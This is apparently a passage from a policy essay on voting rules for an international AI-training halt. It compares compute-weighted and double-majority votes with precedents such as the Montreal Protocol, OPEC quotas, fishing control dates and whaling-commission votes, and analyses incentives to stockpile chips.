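The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the closest precedent for weighting votes by compute, because its first voting rule gave more weight to countries that used more of the chemicals it limits. These chemicals destroy the ozone layer, and were chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans.

Under the original text, reprinted in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the parties had to seek consensus on tighter limits. If they could not reach it, two-thirds of those voting could adopt the limits, provided that this majority represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by the damage it did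 to ozone. As Gallagher (1991) points out in a legal study of the Protocol, such a decision also bound countries that voted against it. An ordinary amendment binds only those that ratify it.

The Protocol set a higher threshold for cancelling a scheduled cut. From mid-1998, each country was to halve its CFC consumption from the 1986 level unless two-thirds of the parties, together accounting for two-thirds of the consumption, decided otherwise. This made the cut harder to cancel than under an earlier draft, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which required only half of the consumption.

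Because this protection covered any departure from the schedule, it also made the cuts harder to tighten. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting* records that when governments prepared to speed up the cuts in March 1990, the chairman of their legal drafting group explained that replacing the scheduled cut with a stricter one would also need approval from countries representing two-thirds of consumption. Most other new limits needed only half. A halt agreement that requires a special majority to change the compute limit should apply that requirement only to raising the limit.

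The same negotiations reopened the voting rule for new limits. A text from March 1990, also published by UNEP, contained two alternatives, and the amendment that the parties adopted in London that June, printed in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), differed from both:

| Version | Share of parties voting | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 Protocol | Two-thirds | Half of total consumption |
| March 1990, first alternative | Two-thirds | Half of total consumption, and two-thirds of developing countries |
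| March 1990, second alternative | Two-thirds | None |
| London Amendment | Two-thirds | A majority of developing countries and a majority of the other parties |

"Developing countries" here means those using less than 0.3 kilograms of the original controlled substances per person each year. These countries had ten extra years to comply. The first alternative would have kept the heavy users' veto and given the developing countries one too. The second would have let enough countries together outvote the heavy users. Under the final version, the industrialised countries kept a veto as a group, but each country in the group had one vote, so Liechtenstein counted for as much as the United States.

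### Why the heavy users gave up their extra weight

Developing countries had over 75% of the world's people but less than 16% of its consumption of these chemicals, according to Gallagher. Under the 1987 rule, even if all developing countries joined, they could not approve a new limit without industrialised countries. Industrialised countries could meet the consumption test on their own and needed developing countries only to reach two-thirds of the parties.

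By 1990 the treaty also needed developing countries because they might cause future ozone damage, even though consumption figures showed that other countries had caused most of it so far. UNEP's executive director told the London meeting that the 60 existing parties already accounted for over 90% of production and consumption. But 100 UN members had not joined, including two newly industrialising nations with over a third of humanity, evidently China and India. Gallagher cites a forecast that India's consumption would grow four-and-a-half-fold by 2010 if unrestrained. Another estimate was that one extra aerosol can per person per year in China would cancel out the whole American reduction.

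The negotiating record supports this explanation only indirectly. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) quotes no government on why the voting rule changed. India's representative said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and the new one met many of their concerns, but did not specifically mention the voting rule. Most of the recorded debate was about money and technology. China's representative promised to recommend ratification, and a year later China announced it would join, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. The voting rule was probably one part of a bargain in which financial help mattered more.

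No country used half of the world's CFCs, but the United States has about 72% of the compute counted by location. If a halt agreement copied the 1987 rule with votes weighted by compute, the United States could block any tightening alone, and its compute would also satisfy the two-thirds test for relaxing the limit. The second problem from 1990 would return, since today's chip counts do not show which countries could build large data centres in ten years.

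The precedent is weaker evidence that the United States would accept a similar change. In 1990 many industrialised countries already wanted faster cuts, had manufacturers working on substitutes, and needed poorer countries' help to achieve those cuts. A government that hoped to resume training would have to give other countries a veto over its own plans, and no substitute for frontier AI is in sight.

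### Seven seats for each group

The London Amendment also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up the controlled chemicals. Its Executive Committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and each group chooses its own members. The first committee included Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia from the developing countries, and the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union from the others.

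If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group. When all 14 members vote, that means at least ten votes, including at least four from each group of seven. Four members of the same group can therefore block a proposal that the other ten support, but four opponents split between the groups cannot.

Gallagher welcomed the equal say as a departure from the weighted voting used by the institutions that usually distribute aid. But at the London meeting, an unnamed major contributor warned that the funding programme should not become a precedent for other negotiations.

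Dividing countries into two groups also leaves some of them badly placed. One developing country complained in London that its consumption per person put it awkwardly between the two categories. Trinidad and Tobago's representative pointed out that environmental change particularly threatened small islands and low-lying countries, and hoped that decision-making bodies would in future represent them explicitly. These countries had a vote within the developing group, but larger countries with different interests could outvote them.

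### Coal producers and seabed miners

The European Coal and Steel Community, which began work in 1952, used a production test that was easier to pass. Its executive, the High Authority, needed the six member governments' assent for certain decisions. A majority was enough if it included at least one country that produced 20% or more of the Community's coal and steel by value, which in practice meant France or West Germany. If the governments split three to three, the High Authority could still win on a second attempt if both France and West Germany supported it.

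The smaller countries therefore could not impose a decision on both large producers, but neither large producer had a veto alone. The equivalent for a halt would be a majority of states that included either the United States or China. This rule would let one of them end the halt with its allies over the other's objection, so it suits partners much better than rivals. At least one recent plan for international control of AI compute is modeled on the Community, but it adopts the Community's strong executive rather than its production test. The plan would also let a minority of members, perhaps 30%, switch off dangerous projects.

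The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives a veto to more groups. Most substantive Council decisions need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority in any one of four chambers can block them. The chambers represent major consumers of the minerals, investors in seabed mining, countries that export the same minerals from mines on land, and developing countries.

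The United States has never joined the International Seabed Authority. Forethought tentatively attributes this to the lack of weighted voting, but that cannot be the whole explanation. The rules agreed in 1994 reserved a Council seat for the largest economy and offered it a share in a group veto. The American government signed them, but the Senate never approved them. The United States could also act alone, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American permits for mining the international seabed outside the Authority.

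### Half the compute and half the people

A double majority for a halt could require support from governments that together have more than half of the world's compute and more than half of its population. The shares below are a rough illustration. The American and Chinese compute figures are the earlier estimates by location, the division of the remaining 18% is invented, and the population figures are rounded.

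| | Share of compute | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4% |
| China | 10% | 17% |
| European Union | 6% | 5% |
| India | 2% | 18% |
| All other countries | 10% | 56% |

The next table shows which coalitions could end the halt under four rules. The last rule requires consent from the United States and China, and from governments that together represent more than half of the world's people.

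| In favour of ending the halt | Compute / population | Compute majority | Double majority | Dual key | Dual key and population majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% / 4% | Ends | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| United States and China | 82% / 21% | Ends | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| United States, China, EU and India | 90% / 44% | Ends | Continues | Ends | Continues |
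| Everyone except China and India | 88% / 65% | Ends | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Everyone except the United States | 28% / 96% | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Everyone except the EU and India | 92% / 77% | Ends | Ends | Ends | Ends |

The double majority would prevent the United States and China from ending the halt by private agreement, as they could under a dual key. Even with the EU and India, they would need the support of other countries that together have more than 6% of the world's people, such as Indonesia and Pakistan. Governments with little compute would have influence as long as they represented large populations.

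The United States could still block a decision alone, because everyone else has only 28% of the compute. Other countries could block one only if they together had at least half of the world's population. For example, China and India could block a decision together with Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil, Bangladesh and Russia, but neither could do it alone.

China would thus have no veto while the United States had one, so Beijing would probably reject the rule. Negotiators could require more than 90% of the compute, but then any group of countries with 10% could block a decision, and China might lose its veto if the members counted chips by owner. Adding the population majority to the dual key would be simpler. Both great powers would keep their vetoes, and the rest of the world would gain a collective one.

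More vetoes make deadlock more likely. A coalition must win both counts, so adding a second test can only reduce the number of winning coalitions. In the earlier example with six members and invented compute shares, if a proposal needs 51 of the 100 compute votes, 31 of the 64 possible ways of voting end the halt. If the supporters must also represent more than half of the members' combined population, only 18 do.

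The same change shifts influence from the United States to India and China. If the other members voted at random, India's and China's chances of deciding the result would each rise from 3% to 25%, while the United States' chance would fall from 97% to 56%. The United States would still have a veto, but it could no longer end the halt with whichever partner was easiest to persuade.

Lifting the halt should require both majorities, but renewing it should not, because a deadlock over renewal would let training resume. Rules for tightening the limit are harder to design. If tightening also required both majorities, a government could block reductions while better algorithms made the limit less effective. If either majority could tighten the limit alone, countries with almost no compute could impose stricter rules on American data centres, and the United States might refuse to join. A small automatic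 reduction each year, unless both majorities voted to cancel it, might be easier to accept and would resemble the Montreal Protocol's scheduled cuts in CFCs.

The GEF and the Montreal Protocol count states rather than people, which would be risky for a halt. The 97 least populous of the UN's 193 members form a majority but have less than 5% of the world's population. A government that wanted to buy support would start with them. Counting people would force that government to win over large countries, but this method also treats each government as speaking for all its citizens, which many do not.

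### When nobody calls a vote

Members of these bodies, like the IMF's directors, seldom vote formally. Formal votes are also rare at the World Bank, according to Forethought. The 1990 London meeting adopted its new limits and the amendment to the voting rule by consensus. A sceptic could conclude that arguing about thresholds wastes negotiators' time.

The usual reply is that governments negotiate with the likely result of a vote in mind. A government that would lose has a reason to accept a modest concession and let consensus form, while a group that could block the decision can hold out for more. At the GEF, one stubborn country can delay a decision, but any Council member can end the delay by demanding a vote.

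The UN climate convention lacks that option. Saudi Arabia blocked the proposed voting rules shortly before the members' first conference in 1995, and the members have never agreed on any, so they rely on consensus. They normally treat consensus as the absence of a stated objection, which allows even a small minority to demand large concessions. Chairs have occasionally declared agreement despite one country's objection, as Mexico's foreign minister did with Bolivia in Cancún in 2010, but a chair would be very unlikely to try this with the United States or China.

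A voting rule's effect on bargaining is hard to measure when no vote takes place. But the ozone negotiators acted as if the rule mattered. They worked out which majority each proposed limit would need and rewrote the rule before adopting everything by consensus. Some developing countries may have cared mainly about equal status, which a rule can confer even if nobody uses it.

Consensus would also be harder to reach on a halt than on environmental grants. The legal scholar Stephen Zamora, whom Forethought cites, observed in 1980 that agencies with weighted voting tended to reach consensus most often, partly because they had well-defined tasks and objective criteria. Governments would have no comparably objective test of whether training was safe to resume. A GEF member that gives way on one project can expect support for another later, but a government that gives way on ending a halt may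 never be able to reverse the decision, so it would have good reason to insist on a formal vote.

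## Would states buy chips to gain votes?

A rule that counts compute, whether alone or as one half of a double majority, might give governments a new reason to buy chips. The agreement would then enlarge the capacity it was supposed to restrain. Nobody has observed a state stockpiling chips for votes on AI, and nobody could have, because no such votes exist. The worry rests on an argument:

1. A state's votes rise with its chips.
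2. Governments value the votes.
3. They can get more chips before officials count them.
4. So governments will buy more chips than they otherwise would, which adds to the world's capacity for forbidden training.

### What a contest for votes would cost

Economists usually study such races with a model named after Gordon Tullock. States compete for a prize worth V, here the value of controlling all the votes, and each wins a share equal to its share of the chips. If state i buys xᵢ chips at a price of c each:

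Gain of state i = V × xᵢ ÷ (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) − c × xᵢ

Each state keeps buying until one more chip would cost more than the votes it brings. With n equal states, each stops at:

x = V × (n − 1) ÷ (n² × c)

If the prize is worth $100 billion, the states spend these amounts:

| Number of states | Each spends | All spend together | Each state's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | 50% |
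| 5 | $16 billion | $80 billion | 20% |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | 10% |

The states end up with the same vote shares as if each had bought a single chip. But no state can stop buying alone without losing votes to the others. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, five states would buy almost 2.6 million chips in total.

The model probably exaggerates the number of competitors. Two governments that both want to keep the halt don't need to buy more chips than each other, because each one's votes help both. If five states form two camps, the race is more like the one between two states, and each state may leave the buying to its allies.

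### Twenty million chips already sold

The model also assumes that no chips exist at the start, whereas companies have bought about 20 million H100-equivalents since 2022. An extra chip therefore adds very little to a state's share. If the prize is worth $100 billion, one more chip gives a state with almost no compute about $5,000 worth of votes. It gives the United States, which already has 72% of the total by location, about $1,400 worth. Neither state would pay $31,000 for a chip to gain those votes.

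However, a chip's owner can earn money by running permitted models on it. If these earnings covered 90% of the price, a chip's votes would need to be worth only about $3,100 to justify the purchase. The small state would then buy chips, but the United States still would not. A halt might also make chips cheaper, because developers would no longer need them for large training runs. A government that expected its survival to depend on superintelligence might value the votes at far more than $100 billion. At $1 trillion, the small state would pay full price for the votes alone. Nobody has a good estimate of this value, so the model can't determine how many chips states would buy.

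Even the five-state race would be small next to commercial demand. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold in the past year. If the stock in H100-equivalents grew as fast, buyers added about 12 million, which would have cost nearly $400 billion at the 2025 price. If it kept growing at that rate, it would add the race's 2.6 million in six or seven weeks. If a halt ended the commercial boom, purchases for votes would be a larger share of the total.

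Factories could not quickly fill a large extra order. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. A government that wanted chips quickly would mostly outbid other buyers, which would raise prices and move votes between countries without adding much capacity. Over several years, the higher prices could pay for new factories. These would be a more lasting problem, since they can supply chips for many years, while an AI chip typically lasts only a few.

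That short life also makes votes more expensive to keep. If chips last four years, a state would need five generations to hold its votes through a 20-year halt, unless broken chips still counted. The draft agreement treats a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so that nobody can hide chips by calling them scrap. If the same register determined votes, governments would have a reason to store broken chips rather than destroy them.

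Companies own most AI chips, but governments would cast the votes, so a government would have to subsidise purchases or make them itself. Developers that want to resume training might buy chips without a subsidy. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work hard at satisfying any condition for relaxing a limit, whatever its purpose, and expects others to try to keep the limit after it has become unnecessary. Under a compute-weighted vote, either side could pursue its aim by buying chips in a friendly country. Relocating or re-registering existing chips might be cheaper, and would add no capacity.

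### One chip against six

Most extra chips would not change any result, because a state's voting power changes only when it crosses a threshold. If China has 10% of 20 million H100-equivalents, it would need about 1.2 million more to exceed 15% and be able to block decisions that require 85%. Those chips would cost about $37 billion, which might seem cheap to a government that feared the halt would end early. To keep China's share at 15% after that, other states would have to buy nearly six chips for every further chip China bought.

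Washington would find it cheaper to keep chips from reaching China than to buy more of its own. American export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment already cover dozens of countries. If votes followed compute, each refused licence would also reduce the buyer's say in ending the halt. The draft by Scher and colleagues would write similar controls into the agreement. Its technical body, whose decisions the United States and China can veto, must approve every transfer of AI chips, with a presumption in favour of transfers between members. Both governments must consent to sales of chipmaking equipment. The two states with the most votes could therefore also limit how many votes other states acquired.

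### OPEC's sudden reserves

OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, has set production quotas for its members for most of the time since 1982. In 1986 they considered eight criteria for a lasting quota formula, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's challenge* (2003). These included oil reserves, production capacity, past output, population and foreign debt. Around the same time, several members announced much larger oil reserves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Comment* (2005), by a former OPEC researcher, counts increases totalling 237 billion barrels in five Gulf countries between 1984 and 1988, including 85 billion in Saudi Arabia and 64 billion in the United Arab Emirates.

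The geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère suspected that the members wanted larger quotas. In Scientific American's *The End of Cheap Oil* (1998), they found no major discovery or technical breakthrough that could justify the increases. The later figures also look odd, because Kuwait reported reserves of exactly 96.5 billion barrels from 1991 to 2002 while pumping almost 8 billion. Resilience's *Revisiting “The End of Cheap Oil”* quotes a retired vice-president of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, who described about 300 billion barrels of the growth in OPEC's reserves as speculative "because of the quotas".

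Some of the increase was probably overdue, since Campbell and Laherrère thought the private companies that made the earlier estimates had been conservative. It is also unclear whether the members had a rule to exploit, and they may have inflated their figures for a formula they never adopted. The former OPEC researcher writes that quotas then depended partly on reserves. But the members never settled the eight criteria, and MEES's *New Study Focuses on Implicit Criteria for Quota Allocation* (1988) reports that they could not agree how much weight each should have. When they revised the quotas in 1993, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Venezuela and Qatar gained and everyone else lost. The Emirates was among the losers, although it had roughly tripled its reported reserves.

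This is better evidence for false reporting than for stockpiling, because a government can overstate its oil reserves more easily than the number of chips in a monitored data centre. Production capacity is a closer parallel to chips, since a country has to build it. The Emirates and Iraq expanded theirs and then pressed for higher quotas, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*. They may have expanded only to sell more oil. But when OPEC+, which adds Russia and other allies, decided to base its targets on capacity from 2027, the Saudi energy minister welcomed the incentive, saying the new method would reward those who invest in production (IENE, *New OPEC+ Production Mechanism Will Help Stabilise Markets, Saudi Energy Minister Says*, 2025).

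An outside firm now measures most OPEC+ members' capacity, and its first results have caused a dispute. It put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, according to Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler's *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (2026). Iraq claims 5.2 million, about 6% more, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*. Kazakhstan also considered its figure too low. These disagreements helped delay a decision for the whole group, which on 29 November postponed using the results. Iraq has warned that it may leave if its quota doesn't rise, and the Emirates left in May.

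### Fleets that hurried south

Fishing offers better evidence of people moving real equipment to win a larger share. When governments began negotiating a body to manage jack mackerel in the South Pacific, they decided to base future quotas on the tonnage of vessels each country deployed from 2007 to 2009. Fleets hurried south to claim a share, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Free-for-all decimates fish stocks in the southern Pacific*. Between 2006 and 2011, the stock fell by 63%.

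The quota rule was only one cause of the collapse. ICIJ's *Looting the Seas III* also blames the rivalries that delayed ratification of binding limits, and the excessive quotas that Chilean companies secured with their government's help. Still, the rule is uncomfortably similar to a compute-weighted vote. Governments based quotas on boats rather than fish caught, and the fleets evidently knew this early enough to send more boats.

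American fishery managers have often seen such rushes, according to the Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Control date*. But the Canadian fisheries official David Bevan, in testimony on openparliament.ca, could not recall fishers investing in advance to get a bigger share of a quota, and he thought it would be "pretty risky". The difference may be whether fishers know the formula in advance. A fisher who has to guess it could borrow money for a larger boat and gain nothing, whereas the South Pacific fleets knew what would count and when. For a halt, the most dangerous course would be to publish a compute formula and count the chips a year or two later. The fastest builders need only about four months for a frontier data centre, so governments would have time to add chips before the count.

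### A reference date in the past

Fishery managers discourage these rushes with a control date, after which newcomers cannot count on a share. The National Marine Fisheries Service (2013) used one for trawlers in the western Gulf of Alaska. Its notice appeared on 21 March and set the date at 1 March, so boat owners who read it were already too late to enter before the cutoff. However, a control date does not commit managers to any particular rule, as the agency explained in an earlier notice about Hawaii, so some owners may gamble that managers will choose another date.

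Article IX of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty opened for signature in July 1968, so a country could not gain the status by testing a bomb in response. But the date also permanently excluded every later nuclear power. India, which first tested in 1974, could join only as a state without nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. The cutoff gave them one more reason to stay out, though all three also had security reasons for wanting the bomb.

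A halt agreement could similarly count the chips each state had on a reference date before negotiations began. This would remove almost all the incentive to buy, but officials would have to reconstruct the count from incomplete records. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, members have up to 120 days after the agreement takes effect to submit their first register of chips. Inspectors could start from that register and use serial numbers and sales records to subtract chips that arrived after the reference date.

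This remedy is harsh on late developers. A country that built its first large data centre in 2030 would get no votes from it in 2045, while the states that had raced hardest before the halt would keep their advantage. Members could update the count every ten years, but governments would buy extra chips as each new count date approached. Members could prevent this by waiting until each decade had ended and then picking the count date at random from within it. A state would then have to keep its extra chips for the whole decade to be sure of benefiting, which would cost far more than buying them shortly before a known date.

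### Smaller rewards for large holdings

The members could also make each extra chip worth fewer votes as a state's holdings grow. If votes are proportional to compute raised to a power r, spending in the contest model is proportional to r. The IMF's exponent of 0.95 would reduce spending by only 5%. A square root (r = 0.5) would halve it, and two states competing for a $100 billion prize would spend $12.5 billion each.

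Weighting votes by the square root of computing power would help late developers. A state with 1% of the world's compute would have about 12% as many votes as the United States, instead of 1.4% under proportional weighting. But the formula would also reward anyone who spread chips among allies, since a million chips would give 1,000 votes in one country and a total of 2,000 if divided equally among four. The United States could place data centres in friendly small states and recover much of the voting power it had lost.

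A cap on each state's share would avoid part of this problem. If no state could have more than 25% of the votes, the United States would already be at the limit and would gain nothing by buying more chips. China, at 10%, would still gain, and so would poorer countries. Both methods would therefore still be unfair, because a government would have to spend money on chips to have a say, even if its people needed clinics more than data centres.

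### A cap on chip production

The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the United States and China jointly limit the number of AI chips the world makes each year. The limit would allow for replacing old chips and a modest expansion for approved uses. It is meant to lengthen the time a state would need to build superintelligence after leaving the agreement, but it could also restrain competition for votes, because the total number of chips would hardly grow.

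Under a global cap alone, states could still bid against each other for the permitted output, and voting shares would shift toward the richest. To keep those shares constant, the members would have to divide each year's chips in proportion to what each state already had. Whoever divided the chips would control future voting shares, and under the draft that would apparently be the two governments with the largest shares.

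This remedy, a production cap with national shares, would deny late developers chips as well as influence. Under a past reference date, they could still buy chips and use them for translation, medical work or anything else the halt permits. The members could soften the cap by reserving the "modest expansion" for countries with little compute, but those countries would then gain votes, and the largest holders might refuse. A cap may be justified as protection against a sudden breakout, but a past reference date would protect the voting formula with less harm to late developers.

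### Votes only for inspected chips

Members could instead count only chips that a state has declared and opened to inspection. This would give governments more reason to declare hidden chips, though it would not stop them from buying more. Under the draft agreement, a state would have to declare the location, type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected, and update this information every 90 days. Inspectors would learn much more from these declarations than from estimates of sales.

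Chips in military data centres would be hard to count because the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites. Members would have to count those chips on weaker evidence or leave them out, and large military powers would object to losing the votes. OPEC+ faces a comparable problem because its American auditor does not assess Russia, Venezuela or Iran, which are under sanctions, according to Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025).

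Late developers would be at a disadvantage mainly because of how a declared site is defined. If a country's universities and hospitals each had too few chips for the draft's monitoring rules to apply, the country could own thousands of chips in total and have no votes. Inspection would also be harder for poorer countries if, as the draft suggests, teams must be able to reach every site within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. The members could let countries register small clusters voluntarily and could fund the inspections from a common budget.

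Inspection would work better if combined with a past reference date. Chips made before that date would count towards a state's votes once it declared them, and later chips would not count. Governments would then have a reason to reveal old chips but not to buy new ones. Some of the revealed chips would have been smuggled, so the United States would have to accept that China could gain votes from hardware obtained in breach of American law. Countries that had fewer chips because they had obeyed the export controls would have good reason to complain.

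## The conflict of interest of states rich in compute

A government with a lot of compute can distort the decision on whether to lift the halt by voting for whatever suits its AI industry, without buying more chips. But every voter has some interest in the result, so an interest alone cannot be grounds for objecting to a state's vote.

Company law offers a way to distinguish a conflict of interest from an ordinary stake. The Delaware Code, which governs most large American companies, defines a shareholder's "material interest" as a benefit, or an avoided loss, that shareholders in general would not share and that is big enough to matter to that shareholder. For a halt, the definition must also require that the benefit give a state a reason to vote one way even if the evidence about safety points the other way. A country that fears mass unemployment has an unusual stake, but good evidence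 that the new models were harmless would change its vote. A country that earns rent from data centres has a conflict of interest because it would want the rent whatever the evidence showed.

### Which way a state leans

Large holdings do not settle how a conflicted state will vote. Each kind of state has selfish reasons on both sides:

| State | Reason to resume training | Reason to continue the halt |
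|---|---|---|
| Leader in AI | Its chips lose value while nobody can train on them, and it would start a new race in front | Followers cannot overtake it, and its companies keep selling the best existing models |
| Follower | It may have built up enough compute to overtake the leader | It may need more time to build chip factories before the race restarts |
| Host of foreign data centres | Its tenants would rent more capacity | Tenants might train their next models at home, and the host would lose business |

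Idle chips, the first motive, can lose their owner a lot of money. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, 100,000 H100 chips cost $3.1 billion. If they last four years, their owner loses about $775 million for each year they sit idle. Running permitted models would recover part of the loss, perhaps most of it. The pressure also fades, because the original chips wear out after four or five years, and only a state that has replaced them still has much to lose. A state with a lead in AI might therefore press to end the halt in its second year but be content to keep its lead by the eighth.

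### The money at stake

US economic growth has depended heavily on AI investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up 4% of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth (Fortune, 2025). Furman thought that without AI, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have replaced about half of that contribution. The 92% also includes imported servers and chips, which add to investment but not to American output. In March 2026, an essay in the IMF's magazine still attributed a large share of US growth to AI-related investment.

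Share prices are the other main support, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, because rising wealth encourages people to spend. In *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, Bivens estimates that if American shares fell from 40 times company profits to 30 times, households would lose about $10 trillion. They typically cut spending by about 2% of such a loss, or $200 billion, roughly 0.65% of GDP. Bivens adds that the real effect might be smaller, partly because AI-related companies account for only 50% to 60% of the market's growth since 2022.

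Some governments also own part of the industry. Intel gave the United States a 10% stake in 2025 in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already won, according to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026). *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone* (Phillips, 2026) values the government's shares at about $61 billion in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Taiwan's government owns about 6% of TSMC. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds.

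These direct stakes matter less than the growth figures. The Intel shares are worth little more than a day of federal spending, and Intel mostly makes processors for ordinary computers and servers, not chips for training AI.

All these figures describe the industry before a halt, so they mainly show why governments would hesitate to start one. By the time governments decided whether to lift it, investors would already have taken their losses. Governments would then be weighing a possible new boom, which is harder to estimate but could be just as tempting.

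### From a company to a vote

A delegate would vote on instructions from home, and companies could influence those instructions. The ministry drafting them would need to know whether training had become safe, and much of the evidence would come from developers that want to train. Companies can also donate to politicians, threaten to move jobs, or remind a finance minister that resuming training would raise tax revenue. If the government owns shares in the companies, the minister already has a financial reason to favour resumption. In a host country such as Malaysia, the pressure could come from a foreign tenant that supplies much of the data-centre industry's income.

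Governments can press companies too. Stan writes that the US Commerce Department told Intel that the deal over its shares was not a negotiation. A government determined to resume could similarly press a developer to present its safety results as favorably as possible. Companies also have different interests in a halt. A chipmaker loses sales, while the developer of the best existing model gains years without a new competitor.

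### The duty to abstain at the United Nations

Article 27(3) of the UN Charter already requires Security Council members to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of their own disputes. Members complied fairly often at first. Security Council Report (2026) cites a count of eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, then 16 failures between 1952 and 1990. According to Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2014), the only pair that consistently complied was India and Pakistan, neither of which had a veto. Each abstained on its dispute with the other while it sat on the Council in the early 1950s. The last member to cite the rule when declining to vote was Argentina in 1960, after Israeli agents abducted the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

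The rule has failed in the cases that mattered most. In March 2014 Russia vetoed a resolution against its planned referendum in Crimea, and no Council member invoked the duty to abstain. On 24 February 2025 Russia vetoed two amendments, which had won nine and eleven votes, to a resolution on the war in Ukraine. The vetoes stood, although Liechtenstein's delegate objected that the resolution itself implied that Russia was a party to the dispute, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Debates Russian Federation’s Security Council Veto of European Amendments* (2025). When the Council debated its working methods that November, nine speakers from outside the Council called on members to respect the rule, but no Council member made the same call.

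The other permanent members have an obvious reason to stay silent, since a precedent against Russia could later force them to abstain too. The text also lets them call a dispute a "situation", deny being a party, or argue that a resolution falls under the Charter's chapter on enforcement, where the duty to abstain does not apply. Opinio Juris' *The Curious Article 27(3) of the UN Charter* (2008) considers the provision nearly worthless because of the enforcement exception. Kato (2025), in *Revitalizing the obligatory abstention rule in the UN Security Council*, maintains that the rule is still binding and that the wording of a draft resolution could determine who the parties are. That would help define the parties, but the Council would still need members willing to enforce the rule.

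### Shareholders without a conflict

When a company does business with its controlling shareholder, that shareholder can vote to approve a price that is bad for the company. Some countries therefore leave the decision to the other shareholders. India made such votes compulsory for large deals under a 2013 law. *Majority-of-Minority Shareholder Voting Rights Can Reduce Expropriation* (Li, 2022) examined 348 of these votes from the first two years. In 9.8% of them, more than a quarter of the votes cast opposed the deal, compared with 0.6% for other resolutions at the same companies. Companies more affected by the rule then made fewer deals with insiders than comparable companies. Share prices rose on news that the rule was likely to pass, so investors apparently expected it to stop more bad deals than good ones.

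In 2011, Israel gave minority shareholders a veto over the executive pay of controlling shareholders and their relatives. *The Effect of Minority Veto Rights on Controller Tunneling* compares these executives with others at Israeli companies and estimates that the reform cut their pay by 10% on average. But investors used the veto selectively, forcing huge pay cuts on some executives and leaving others alone. An article about Israel on the CLS Blue Sky Blog warns that raising the required majority of minority votes can give power to large institutions, which mostly side with management.

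Delaware is more lenient. A deal with a controlling shareholder is safe from most lawsuits if an informed committee of directors without a conflict approves it, even if the other shareholders never vote. Only a buyout that takes the company private needs approval from both the committee and the other shareholders, and a court can still accept either kind of deal without these approvals if it was fair. The state's Supreme Court upheld these rules in February 2026, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of DGCL Amendments Adopted as SB 21* (2026) explains that the case began with a shareholder's complaint that a company had overpaid its majority owner for an asset. A committee had approved the price without a vote by the other shareholders.

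The Indian and Israeli safeguards worked reasonably well, but under conditions that a halt would lack. A court can cancel a deal that a controlling shareholder forces through. The other shareholders own the same kind of shares as the controlling shareholder, so they lose money if they block a deal that would have benefited the company.

### Votes for whales

The International Whaling Commission has no rule against voting in one's own interest. Under its convention, reproduced by GovInfo, each member has one vote, and changes to the catch rules need three-quarters of the votes cast. Any country, even a landlocked one, can join for a modest fee.

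Both sides used this openness. The early members all hunted whales commercially. Between 1976 and 1982 many wealthy countries without a whaling industry joined, and in 1982 the Commission voted for a moratorium on commercial whaling, which took effect in 1986. Membership then grew from 40 countries in 1991 to 70 in 2006. Many of the newcomers were poor countries that voted with Japan, including landlocked Mali and Mongolia, while others, mostly in Europe, joined the opposing side.

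Critics accused Japan of using aid to buy votes on whaling. Its alternate commissioner replied, in Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), that India received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, even though India opposed whaling and St Vincent supported it. But India had about 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received roughly 50 times as much aid per person, and each country had one vote.

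*Foreign aid and voting in international organizations* (Dippel, 2015) offers better evidence. After a country joined the whaling side, Japanese aid to it rose by about $18 per person a year within two years and stayed higher. For a country of 100,000 people, that is $1.8 million a year. Aid from the United States, Britain and France fell by a similar amount, but part of the fall came before the country changed sides, so it may have been a cause of the change rather than a punishment for it. Dippel's method shows that aid and votes moved together, but it does not show that anyone struck a bargain.

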